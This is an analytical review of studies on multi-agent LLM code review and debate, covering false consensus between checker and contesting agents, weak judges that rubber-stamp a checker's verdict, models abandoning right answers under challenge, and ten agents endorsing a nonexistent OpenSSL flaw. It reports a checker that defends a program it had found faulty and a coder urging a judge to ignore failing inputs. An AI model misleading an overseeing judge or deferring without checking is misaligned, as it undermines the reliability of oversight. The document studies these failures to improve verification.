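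- *Plausible*: the comment is correct and reasonable, but no human made it.
- *Fabricated*: the comment refers to code that the reviewer never saw, makes a false claim or describes a bug that does not exist.

Only a fabricated comment is clearly a false alarm. A plausible one may report a real defect that human reviewers didn't write down. The judge's labels are also uncertain. Kumar compared them with an independent application of the same criteria to 30 comments, and the two agreed on 25. With so few comments, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

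Qiu and Gill measure F1 over comments that match human ones, so a review can score higher by dropping a correct comment that no human made. Their scores are also hard to reconcile with Kumar's, whose eight models found at most 31% of the problems that humans had raised. At that recall, F1 can't exceed 0.47 even with perfect precision, yet a single checker reached 0.495 in Qiu and Gill's test. One of Kumar's models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successor to the model that Qiu and Gill used, so the gap more likely comes from how the studies count matches than from a better model. Qiu and Gill's F1 scores are useful for comparing their own methods, but not for judging how many defects an AI reviewer finds.

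Even those comparisons are uncertain, because Qiu and Gill don't report how much F1 varies across pull requests. If we guess a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.025 to 0.035, depending on how closely their scores correlate across pull requests. The original protocol scored 0.038 lower than a single checker, which would be 1 to 1.5 standard errors. This gives no evidence that the argument between agents improved reviews, and weak evidence that it made them worse.

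### Two routes to false consensus

Qiu and Gill read individual exchanges to find out why the score was so low, and describe two cases.

In one pull request, the checker found a real bug and added two or three hedged concerns. The contesting agent was supposed to filter this list, but it accepted every item and added another speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each flag into a separate comment. The judge labelled three of the five comments fabricated, and F1 for that pull request was 0.250. Jain and colleagues measured the same tendency to agree in their panel of auditors, but the auditor here could do further harm by adding new errors.

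Qiu and Gill attribute the "fabricated" labels to comments that were thin or speculative. But under Kumar's criteria, a correct but unproven concern should count as plausible, not fabricated. So either the extra flags made false claims or the judge was stricter than its instructions.

The other case is the dropped bug from the first section, where the contesting agent gave up a valid concern after a confident reply that cited no code. F1 for that pull request was 0.286. MARS caught the same bug and scored 0.667. Its reviewers don't see each other's replies, so they can't persuade one another to drop a finding, although the meta-reviewer can still reject it.

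Qiu and Gill call both outcomes *false consensus*, or agreement that the evidence does not support. They attribute it to the structure of the exchange, which ends when the contesting agent writes "agree". An agent biased toward finishing is therefore inclined to agree, and a confident-sounding reply is enough to persuade it. No judge decides between the two agents. False consensus looks like independent confirmation to anyone who sees only the final review.

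Approving speculative flags lowers precision, while dropping real ones lowers recall. Having the contesting agent dispute more flags would remove more of the speculative ones, but also some real ones. If the checker instead withdrew fewer flags when challenged, it would keep false alarms along with real findings.

### Three verdicts and a duty to cite code

The repair changes only the prompts. Instead of "agree" or "disagree", the contesting agent must choose one of three verdicts, and the checker has a fixed way of responding to each:

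- *Agree*: the checker keeps every flag unchanged.
- *Disagree, with evidence*: the contesting agent cites code that contradicts a flag. The checker revises the flag or drops it.
- *Disagree, with a concern*: the contesting agent doubts a flag but has no contradicting code to cite. The checker must either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or cite code that refutes it and drop the flag.

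Under the original rule, a doubt and a refutation carried the same label, and the checker could answer either with a confident sentence. Now the checker must go back to the code when the contesting agent raises a doubt. The prompt warns the contesting agent not to use a concern to dismiss a flag, and warns the checker not to drop a flag just because someone called it speculative.

A checker might flag a possible division by zero in a function that averages a list. The contesting agent could cite an earlier line that returns when the list is empty, and that evidence would remove the flag. If the agent only suspects that callers never pass an empty list, it has raised a concern, and the checker would then have to find either the unguarded division or the guard.

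The rules don't cover cases where the checker can find no code that supports or refutes a finding, such as when the answer depends on a file outside the change. No program verifies the citations, so a model can quote a real line that doesn't support its claim.

The new rules would also handle the second failure better than the first. Both forms of disagreement apply only to flags the checker has already raised, so a separate rule requires the checker to include any missed bug the contesting agent names. This rule would have kept the bug in the review in the second case, because the checker could no longer argue it away. But the rule doesn't require a code citation, so it would also have forced the contesting agent's speculative addition into the review in the first case. The checker would also have to keep all the hedged flags in that case unless the contesting agent, which had agreed with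 them, now questioned them.

With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score of any method on this benchmark. Assuming the spread guessed above, the 0.076 rise is two to three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. The 0.030 lead over two independent checkers is only about one standard error, so it could be. Qiu and Gill report only F1, so it's unclear whether the gain came from raising fewer false alarms or catching more real defects.

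Qiu and Gill also appear to have tuned the repair on the same pull requests they used to evaluate it. They found the failures in SWE-PRBench reviews, rewrote the prompts to prevent them, and tested the new prompts on the same number of pull requests from that benchmark, without mentioning a separate test set. Kumar's full collection has 350 pull requests, so 250 others were available. The risk of overfitting is moderate, because they made only one revision and the new wording contains nothing specific to any project. The comparison with other methods is still uneven, because those methods weren't revised in response to their mistakes.

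The repair was also not tested on the other two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, where the results come from the original two-verdict version. Qiu and Gill's claim that structured disagreement reliably fixes false consensus therefore rests on one prompt change and one set of reviews.

### Two issues, two kinds of intervention

Two of the SWE-bench Verified issues show what the original exchange can do to a repair.

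The first concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When several charts share an axis, a user can hide the duplicate labels. Clearing a chart brought the hidden labels back, because the function that clears it also wiped the settings that hid them. Zero-shot and MARS both changed the code that calls that function, adding 45-line and 50-line patches to restore the settings afterwards. Both patches failed the hidden tests.

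Adversarial Review's checker began with the same mistake. The contesting agent caught it at once, the two agreed, and the coder changed the reset itself so that it kept the settings. The patch took about 20 lines and was the only one to pass. In this case, the dispute corrected a diagnosis that pointed to the symptom instead of the cause before the coder acted on it, rather than removing a false alarm.

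The second issue, from the astronomy library astropy, is a request for a `header_rows` option when writing tables in RST, a text format. The option lets a table have a second heading line, for instance for units. Zero-shot added the option to the writing code in 24 lines and passed. Under Adversarial Review, the checker asked during the planning phase what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the contesting agent didn't object that this was outside the request. The coder then removed a fixed setting, `start_line = 3`, and added a `read()` method, resulting in a 32-line patch that failed.

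Qiu and Gill present this as scope creep, in which the agents turned a speculative worry into needless edits. Astropy's own code suggests otherwise, because the project made the same two changes. A copy of the older version, on a site run by the operating-system project DragonFly BSD, contains `start_line = 3` and no `header_rows` option. The current version, by Gibbons, in *Source code for astropy.io.ascii.rst*, has the option, lacks the fixed setting and includes a `read()` method.

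Counting from zero, a table with one heading line has a border on line 0, the heading on line 1, another border on line 2 and data from line 3. A second heading line pushes the data to line 4, so code that always starts reading at line 3 would begin on the border. The new method computes the starting line as 2 plus the number of heading lines.

The checker's question was therefore a good one, even though the issue asked only about writing. The patch still failed, most likely because the coder made an error in implementing a sensible change. Qiu and Gill propose a contesting agent with a stricter sense of scope as a remedy. Such an agent would have prevented this test failure, but only by suppressing a legitimate concern. The case also shows that a dispute over a flag can depend on what the request covers, which neither agent can settle by citing code.

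### Is one agent enough?

Li, Dam and Ahmed argued in *When Single Agent Is Enough* (November 2026) that code review rarely needs several agents. They tested two pairs of systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 328 changes to Java code. In the first pair, Hydra Reviewer splits the work among 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of quality such as security or naming, and then merges their comments, while C-ChatGPT puts all 18 aspects into one prompt. Both systems in the second pair can use tools to look up context and detect faults. MA-ReAct gives each specialist agent one detection tool and lets the agents pass control between them, while SA-ReAct gives one agent every tool.

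| System | Design | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Requests a change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer | Many agents | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| C-ChatGPT | One agent | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| MA-ReAct | Many agents | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| SA-ReAct | One agent | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

Language models also graded the single agents' comments as clearer, shorter and more relevant. When another model revised the code using the comments, Hydra Reviewer's comments led to significantly more quality problems than C-ChatGPT's on 15 of the 18 aspects. The results for the tool-using pair were about even. The case for one agent is strong in the first pair, where the single agent wrote better comments using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

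The second pair is less clear. MA-ReAct wrote fully accurate comments 74.9% of the time, against 63.6% for the single agent. Li and colleagues call this gap slight, but chance does not easily explain a gap that large across 328 changes. The single agent more often mixed correct points with errors or irrelevant material, which matters more than conciseness in a system meant to avoid false alarms. The single agent's lead on "validity", as Li and colleagues call it, is also less of an advantage than it sounds. A comment counts as valid if it explicitly asks for an improvement to the code, so a checker that found fault with everything would score well.

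More importantly, these systems divide the work of finding faults among agents, but none has an agent that challenges another's findings and gets an answer. Hydra Reviewer filters comments when it merges them, and each of its agents checks that its comment fits its assigned aspect, but the agents don't respond to one another. The study is good evidence against adding specialists by default, at least with a small older model. Qiu and Gill's results agree with it, since two checkers did no better than one on LiveCodeBench, and MARS, with four reviewing agents, scored 0.501 on SWE-PRBench against 0.495 for a single checker.

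Qiu and Gill's own results are still the closest evidence on the value of a contesting agent. On SWE-PRBench, the original exchange scored 0.038 below a single checker and the repaired one scored 0.038 above it, but chance could explain either difference. Qiu and Gill didn't count how many flags the contesting agent got withdrawn, or how many of those were false. A fair test would count both and give a single checker the same number of tokens and revisions as the pair.

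## Debate over programming solutions: does a rebuttal help the judge?

The debate experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026 lets the coder answer the checker and has a weaker model act as judge. Adversarial Review does neither. Hidden tests determine whether each program is correct, so the researchers could count how often the judge approved a faulty program or rejected a sound one. Hearing from a checker made the judge much more accurate with one of three pairs of models, but no more accurate with the other two. Rebuttals barely changed the judge's accuracy with any of the three pairs.

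### Who argues, and what the judge reads

The coder writes a solution to a programming-contest problem. The checker reads it, reasons about it and declares whether it agrees that the solution is correct. The two agents then debate for two rounds. They write at the same time in each round, so neither sees the other's speech until the next one. The coder's first speech can still be a rebuttal, because both agents have the checker's declaration from the start. Neither agent may change sides. Nobody runs the code at any stage. After the debate, the judge reads the problem, the program and the exchange, and gives one verdict on the program and another on the checker's stance.

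Elasky and colleagues compared four versions, which differ only in what the judge reads besides the problem:

- *Solution only*: the coder's program.
- *Consultancy*: the program and the coder's speeches in its defence, with no checker.
- *Opening-only debate*: the program and the checker's declaration, with no speeches.
- *Full debate*: the program, the declaration and both rounds of speeches.

Consultancy is the usual baseline in research on debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when they randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to defend. Such a consultant often has to argue for an answer it would not have chosen. Elasky and colleagues let the coder defend its own code and let the checker agree with it, which is closer to how a coding pipeline works.

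The 976 problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with improved tests. In each of the three pairs, one model plays both coder and checker, and a smaller model judges. In the first pair, Qwen3.5-122B can solve 74% of the problems by itself, and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, can solve 65%. In the second, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B can solve 68% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, 59%. In the third, Qwen3.5-35B can solve 65% and its judge, Qwen3-4B, 52%.

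### One pair gained and two did not

The table shows macro-F1, which weights "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts equally. The column for the checker's own verdicts is calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Coder and checker / judge | Checker's own verdicts | Solution only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
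| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0 percentage points with the large Qwen pair. The differences for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than three to five points.

The large Qwen judge improved because it approved about 33% of faulty programs after a full debate, compared with about 61% after hearing only the coder. It rejected just under 5% of sound programs in both cases. On 120 visual logic puzzles, two pairs of Gemini and Claude models gained 14.0 and 15.7 points from debate, so the effect isn't limited to one model family or to code.

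In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) posted an update titled *When does debate help a weak judge?* A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied that guessing at the two judges' approval rates would produce a difference of only about one point. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points with the large Qwen pair, and by an insignificant 1.3 and 0.6 points with the other two pairs.

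The gain depends heavily on how well the judge does without a checker. Simplifying the judge's instructions halved the gain to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the checker, reduced it to 3.3 points, and making both changes left 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The judge scored 0.83 to 0.85 with a checker in all four combinations, so the gain shrank because the judge's score without one rose.

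In an earlier attempt, reported in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges who saw only the answers did as well or better. They later blamed part of this on faulty benchmark tasks. When they reviewed one of the benchmarks, BigCodeBench, they found problems with the specification or tests in 57% of its tasks.

### The judge mostly inherits the checker's verdict

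Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the checker is better than the unaided judge at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and the judge tests the checker's claims instead of summarising them.

The results in the table fit the first condition. The large Qwen checker scored 19 points higher than its judge did alone. The small Qwen checker scored about the same as its judge, and the gpt-oss checker scored 6 points lower than its judge.

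But the table also suggests that the debate was unnecessary. After reading the large Qwen checker's argument, the judge scored slightly below the checker's own verdicts, so a pipeline could have accepted those verdicts directly, without a judge. With gpt-oss, the judge did at least as well without any arguments. The small Qwen judge scored a point or two higher with the checker's opening argument, but that difference could be chance.

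The error rates below show what this means for disputed flags. Each cell gives false alarms (sound programs that were rejected), then missed defects (faulty programs that were approved), both as a share of all programs.

| Coder and checker / judge | Checker's own verdicts | Solution only | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% / 7.2% | 4.7% / 17.0% | 3.4% / 7.9% | 3.4% / 8.7% |
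| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 3.0% / 17.3% | 3.7% / 13.0% | 3.2% / 14.9% | 3.4% / 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 10.7% / 13.0% | 13.8% / 11.3% | 11.4% / 11.1% | 7.5% / 14.9% |

The large Qwen checker wrongly rejected 3.5% of programs. After reading the coder's defence, the judge wrongly rejected 3.4%, and it approved a few more faulty programs than the checker had. This judge did better with debate than alone, but debate did not correct the checker.

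In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was lower when the checker was wrong than when it was right. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 with the large Qwen pair, from 0.90 to 0.56 with gpt-oss and from 0.78 to 0.52 with the small Qwen pair. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the checker's view. The programs that a checker misjudges are probably harder to assess, so deference may explain only part of the drop.

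### How often the judge did its own checking

Evidence for the second condition comes from Claude Opus, which reviewed the transcripts and marked whether each judge had worked something out for itself, for instance by tracing the code or building a counterexample. The large Qwen judge did so in 94% to 99% of its correct verdicts, whatever it had read. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a checker, but in only 16% with the checker's opening and 31% in a full debate. The small Qwen judge's rate fell from 61% to 67% without a checker to 25% with the opening and 53% in a full debate.

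These rates cover only correct verdicts, and no human checked the labels. They also don't rule out rubber-stamping, because a judge can write out a trace and still adopt the checker's conclusion.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the judge's checking. In the two pairs that failed to gain, the judge did less checking, but the checker also had little or no advantage to offer, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from adopting the checker's verdicts. In the one gpt-oss debate that the paper prints in full, the checker's opening is the single word "DISAGREE". If that was typical, a judge who read only the opening had no claim to test, which may partly explain the 16%.

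### Removing the rebuttals

With the large Qwen pair, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches on 96.3% of problems. The speeches turned 22 rejections into approvals and 14 approvals into rejections, and the error rate rose by 0.8 points. With gpt-oss, 93.6% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the error rate fell by 1.1 points. On the logic puzzles, 94% of the verdicts stayed the same with the large Qwen pair and 99% with gpt-oss. For the large Qwen pair, the speeches increased the number of tokens per problem from about 31,000 to 60,000.

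The small Qwen judge was easier to sway. The speeches turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections. In the table, its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of programs, while its missed defects rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Each change amounts to about 38 programs, so the rebuttals made this judge more likely to approve programs but no more accurate.

Consultancy, in which the coder defends its solution unopposed, had little effect on code. Judges scored within about three points of what they scored when shown the solution alone. On the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower after hearing the coder's defence than after seeing only its solution. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultancy often led judges to agree with wrong answers.

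This experiment doesn't show that rebuttals are useless in general. Every speech in these debates came from reading the code, which the judge also had, so the judge could in principle have found anything the speeches contained. A rebuttal that reports what happened when someone ran the program would give the judge new information, but the experiment included no rebuttals of that kind.

Second, the debate rules did not let the checker change its position after a rebuttal. In one debate, the checker traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The coder pointed out the missing line, but the checker repeated the same trace. In Adversarial Review, the checker could have withdrawn its error report after the coder's rebuttal.

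### A debate about a tree

In one transcript from the large Qwen pair, a poor argument led to a correct verdict. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must find a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.

The sum is smallest when every other node is a child of the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have size 1, which gives 2*n* − 1. The coder's program used *n* as the minimum instead, so for any *s* from *n* to 2*n* − 2, it printed "Yes" and a tree with the wrong sum.

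The checker agreed with the program. In its opening, the checker claimed to trace five inputs, including `2 2`, and marked all five as correct. But a two-node tree always has a sum of 3, so the right answer to `2 2` is "No".

While drafting its first speech, the checker derived the 2*n* − 1 bound and concluded that the program would fail on `2 2`. It then referred to its instruction to keep defending its position and wrote that the solution was correct. The transcript includes this reasoning as part of the speech, so the other agents probably read it. In its next speech, the coder asked the judge to give less weight to "hypothetical boundary inputs" such as `2 2`.

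The judge traced `3 3`, an input nobody had mentioned, and found that the program printed a tree whose sum was 5. It ruled that the program was wrong and that the checker had been wrong to agree.

A summary elsewhere in the paper credits the checker with raising the objection, but in the full transcript the checker defended the program throughout. The rule against changing sides nearly hid a defect that the checker had already found, and there is no reason to keep that rule in a working pipeline.

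The program has a second fault that none of the three agents noticed. It records each new node's number one too high. For the input `3 6`, which asks for a simple chain, it prints `1 3`, making node 3 its own parent. In its "trace" of one sample input, the checker described what a correct program would do and reported the output `1 1 2 3 4`, but the program prints `1 1 3 3 5`. That second output is also valid, so the sample didn't expose the fault.

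### A good rebuttal of a bad reason

The gpt-oss transcript has the opposite outcome. The task is to find how many grid points someone must block to seal off a disc of radius *n*. The program prints four times the smallest power of two not less than *n*, with a special case for zero. This matches the three sample answers of 4, 8 and 16 for radii 1, 2 and 3. For radius 4 it prints 16, but the correct answer is 20.

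The checker was right to disagree, but it wrongly claimed that the program printed 4*n*, which would give 12 for radius 3. The coder correctly replied that it did not. The judge made a table of five inputs, found no errors and approved the program with 99% confidence. For radius 10, the table lists 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer. The correct answer is 56, so the judge had taken its expected value from the formula it was supposed to test.

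The coder had refuted the checker's objection but had not shown that the program worked. Checkers often reject faulty code for the wrong reason, so a judge that rules only on who won the argument can easily approve that code.

### Instructions on bias and proof

The judge's instructions describe the coder's defence of its own code as potentially biased, because the coder has an incentive to deny bugs. The judge must trace any disputed input itself before accepting or rejecting the claim, and must also trace at least one example. To reject a program, it needs a concrete failing input and a traced wrong output; an argument that the code looks as if it could fail isn't enough. When in doubt, it should lean towards "correct".

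Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions all at once. With the large Qwen pair's original judge, the scores without a checker rose by about 8 points, from 0.66 to 0.75 for the solution alone and from 0.69 to 0.77 for consultancy. The scores with a checker hardly changed. The gpt-oss judge scored 2 to 7 points lower in every version, partly because it began to return verdicts in a broken format.

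The researchers suggest that the sceptical wording led the Qwen judge to overrule correct programs. They had seen the judge invent bugs. In one debate, the coder and the checker both rightly said that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it, claiming that a line would write to position −1 of a list, although the line directly above prevents this.

The error counts suggest another cause. When given only the solution, this judge wrongly rejected 4.7% of programs and wrongly approved 17.0%. Eliminating all the wrong rejections would have raised its score only to about 0.71, so it must also have caught more faulty programs to reach 0.75. The most likely explanation is that two of the removed instructions, the demand for a concrete failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct", had favoured approval.

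Requiring a checker to provide a failing input is reasonable because the checker claims that a fault exists. But a judge working alone under the same requirement has a reason to approve any program for which it can't find a failing input by hand. The judge also simulates the code instead of running it, so a failure it traces may be a hallucination.

### Who gives way when challenged

A judge can also fail by yielding to whoever spoke last. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much this depends on how an objection is presented. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five collections and selected those on which two models disagreed. They then showed the first model the second's answer and reasoning, either in a follow-up message from a user challenging the first model's answer or in a new prompt that contained the question and both answers side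 by side and had the model choose between them.

The model's original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in all the others. The table shows averages over the eight models and includes two follow-up challenges without reasons.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
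| Follow-up, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| Follow-up, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| Follow-up, "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

A flat assertion was the most persuasive challenge, and it made models drop three quarters of their right answers. Susceptibility varied widely between models. When challenged in a follow-up with full reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B dropped 80% of its right answers and GPT-4.1 dropped 24%. When the two answers were shown side by side, the rates were 43% and 13%. GPT-4o mini was an exception and changed its answer more often in the side-by-side format.

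Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side format because it has the largest difference between good and bad changes, but the advantage is small. If half of the original answers were right, a model would end up correct about 62% of the time side by side and 61% after a follow-up. The format mainly affects which mistakes a model makes, because models kept more of both their right and their wrong answers in the side-by-side format.

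When a second agent disputes a checker's flag, a genuine flag corresponds to a right answer and a false alarm to a wrong one. If the rates carried over, a judge using the side-by-side format would uphold 14 more of every 100 genuine flags, but also 11 more of every 100 false alarms. The format would therefore lead to fewer mistakes overall if more than about 43% of the flags were genuine. The checker in the first section's worked example has about that precision, so the two formats would lead to about the same number of mistakes for it. A missed defect usually does more harm than a needless edit, which favours the side-by-side format.

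These rates may not apply to code review, because they come from multiple-choice questions and models more than a year old, and because a message from a user may carry more authority than one from another agent. But the weakness is the same as in Adversarial Review, where one confident reply led to a real bug being dismissed. The judge in a debate has no earlier answer to abandon.

### Asking the coder questions before a second review

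*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews better when it can question the author before deciding, as some human reviewers do. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five errors that Song had planted. In the basic version, it reviewed each item once. In the extended version, it also wrote questions, a separate session of the model answered them as the author, and a new session reviewed the item again with those questions and answers.

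The second review raised the average number of planted errors found per item from 2.6 to 3.0, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 5.2 to 8.5, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. A second reviewer who saw only the questions, without the author's answers, scored 0.293, which was not significantly different. For the ten programs alone, F1 was 0.354 after one review, 0.308 after a second review with only the questions, and 0.284 after a second review with both questions and answers.

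Reviewers also began to report mistakes in the author's answers, which accounted for three of the four new findings in one pilot case. Telling the model not to criticise the answers reduced false alarms in the pilot only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

Song concludes that one round is best, but a second round could not have reduced false alarms in this design. The second review's findings were added to the first's, and the reviewer could not withdraw a flag after hearing an answer. The scoring also penalizes repeated findings, which are common in second reviews. If repeats are ignored, the averages give an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.37 for two, a smaller loss than when repeats are counted.

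Additional independent reviews helped only when they could remove findings. Keeping only the findings that at least two of three reviews shared gave the best score in the experiment, 0.393, while pooling all findings from two reviews gave the worst, 0.263. The best score was only a small improvement over a single review.

### What to show a judge, and when

These results suggest an order for presenting a dispute to a judge, although no experiment has tested the whole of it.

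A team should first test whether it needs a judge by scoring three sets of verdicts on programs whose correctness it already knows: the checker's, the judge's on the code alone, and the judge's after seeing the checker's flags. If the third set doesn't score highest, the judge or the checker is adding computation without improving the result. None of the three coding pairs clearly passed this test.

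If a judge is worth having, it should see the specification, the code and the flag. The flag should give an input, the expected output and the reason for expecting it. Leaving out the checker's overall verdict and confidence would be sensible, because judges tend to copy the verdict. The judge should work out the expected output from the specification before looking at what the program does. The gpt-oss judge skipped that step when it wrote 64 for radius 10.

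The coder's reply belongs next to the checker's error report in the judge's prompt, but only if it cites a line of code, a sentence of the specification or the result of a run. A general defence of the design makes the prompt longer and may push a weak judge towards approving the code. If new evidence arrives after the judge has ruled, a new session should decide the case from the full record, so that the judge isn't answering a challenge to its own verdict.

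Once the checker has flagged an error and the second agent has replied, further argument is unlikely to help. The checker should be free to change its verdict in either direction, including when it finds a fault in code it had approved. If the reply refutes the checker's reason, the judge still has to decide whether the code is correct. If the judge can neither confirm the failing input nor rule it out, it should be able to return "undecided", an option that Elasky and colleagues' judges did not have. An undecided case needs a test, because another argument would only draw on the same code.

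## Refute-or-Promote: many agents agree on a flaw that does not exist

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, nobody could run the disputed program. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which ten agents agreed on a flaw that a single test disproved. After that, running a disputed program became compulsory.

The agents searched existing software for defects, so the study has checkers and contesting agents but no coder. The targets included OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet; wolfSSL, a similar library; libfuse, which lets ordinary programs provide file systems; and lcms2, which converts colours between devices. Agarwal also tried the method on compilers and on the written standard for C++.

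### Agents with orders to disprove

At least three checkers work in parallel. Each has its own part of the code and its own background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of heavily edited files. Each must also say why its flag might be wrong. The flags then pass through four stages.

| Stage | Agents | What they see | Mistake it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One argues for the flag, two against | The two opponents see only the bare claim | Faulty reasoning that sounds convincing |
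| B | Two argue for it, three against | One opponent sees everything, one only the claim, and one (a stronger model) a partial summary | Errors that reviewers copy from a shared account |
| C | Agents run a test, then reassess severity | The running program | False beliefs about what the code does |
| D | At least one agent from another model family | A short summary and where to start reading | Errors that models of one family share |

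The contesting agents in the first two stages have a "kill mandate", Agarwal's term for an order to disprove the flag. The mandate is meant to counter the agreeableness that Jain and colleagues measured by directing the agents to look for evidence against the flag. In Stage A, one refutation grounded in the code is enough to reject a flag.

Agarwal withholds context because a reviewer who starts from someone else's argument tends to stay close to it. An agent given only the claim has to work out the rest from the code. In the wolfSSL campaign, three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. An agent that started without their reasoning found the mistake, but it was also a stronger model, so the case doesn't show which difference mattered.

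Stage C is the compulsory test. A flag with a strong argument but no confirmation can go on to Stage D provisionally, but under Agarwal's rule, nobody reports a flaw to a project without confirming it. The C++ standard can't be run, so disagreement between compilers or acceptance by the standards committee replaces the test.

### What the rejection rates measure

The campaign produced roughly 171 security flags. Agents rejected about 63% of them in Stage A and about 42% of the remainder in Stage B. Across all stages, they rejected about 135, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the settled protocol, on lcms2 and wolfSSL, they rejected 25 of 30 flags, or 83%. With so few flags, the underlying rejection rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

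The figures for each stage are rough. Rejecting 63% of 171 flags and then 42% of the rest makes about 134 rejections, which leaves almost none for the last two stages, yet Agarwal credits Stage D alone with about five. The numbers probably conflict because one person sorted the rejections into stages afterwards and merged several rounds of searching. Still, agents clearly rejected most flags by reading and arguing, before any test.

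A high rejection rate doesn't show that the process is accurate, because throwing out 79% of flags at random would give the same rate. It is more useful to check how many of the surviving flags were genuine. About 36 security flags survived, and Agarwal lists four CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and eight other fixes that projects merged. If each of these came from a separate flag, outsiders had accepted about a third of the survivors. More may be genuine, since some proposed fixes were still awaiting review. The paper's headline total of "36+ outcomes" is a different count that includes more than 20 findings in written specifications.

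Most flags on mature software are probably false, because real defects are rare there. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explained this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Newly generated code has more defects than a library that experts have examined for years, so a coding pipeline that rejected four flags in five would probably reject more correct ones.

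### Ten reviewers and one test

The compulsory test came out of an early campaign on OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn protected information from how the library responded to altered encrypted messages. All ten agents assigned to review the claim, including a senior arbiter, endorsed it. The campaign used more than 80 agents, and Agarwal writes in some passages that all of them endorsed the flaw. The detailed account mentions only the ten, so ten is the safer figure.

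A separate agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. If the claim was right, two of the responses should have differed, but they were identical. All the reviewers had made the same false assumption about what the library does with such messages, so their agreement added no evidence for it. This was false consensus on a larger scale than in Adversarial Review. Nobody had run such a test earlier, although it was possible all along. Agarwal partly blames a habit from the work on the C++ standard, where reasoning about the text was the only method available.

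The test ruled out only the mechanism that the ten agents had proposed. In its June security advisory, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a real flaw of the same general kind in the same part of the library. The agents had not found this flaw, which appears to arise in a different way, and their argument was still wrong. OpenSSL rated the flaw low severity because it knew of no exposed application, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42768* also describes exploitation as unlikely in typical use. A team that took the test as proof that the whole module was free of such leaks would have been mistaken.

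Agarwal's second OpenSSL campaign, with compulsory tests, found a different defect, which OpenSSL confirmed in the same advisory and rated as moderate.

### A test that found its own output

A test can also report a flaw that does not exist. In the wolfSSL campaign, an agent wrote a program to show that the library leaked a secret value. The program computed such a value itself, detected that computation and reported it as a leak. Agarwal then added a rule that tests must measure the target's behaviour, not their own.

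Dolan-Gavitt (2025) described a similar failure a year earlier in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. An agent appeared to prove that it could read a protected file on another machine, but because of a mistake with quotation marks, it was reading the file on its own machine. In both cases, the program ran and produced the expected evidence, so an agent that only checked whether the test had succeeded would have accepted the evidence.

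The Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the demonstration work against the real code and run for someone who didn't write it. This would expose a test that depends on its author's machine, but it would not by itself expose the wolfSSL test, because that test would have found its own output on any machine.

### A real defect that every agent rejected

The lcms2 flaw, by contrast, was real. The library multiplied several numbers to calculate a size, and the result could be too large for the space reserved for it. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-41254*, the code checked for this overflow only after doing the multiplication.

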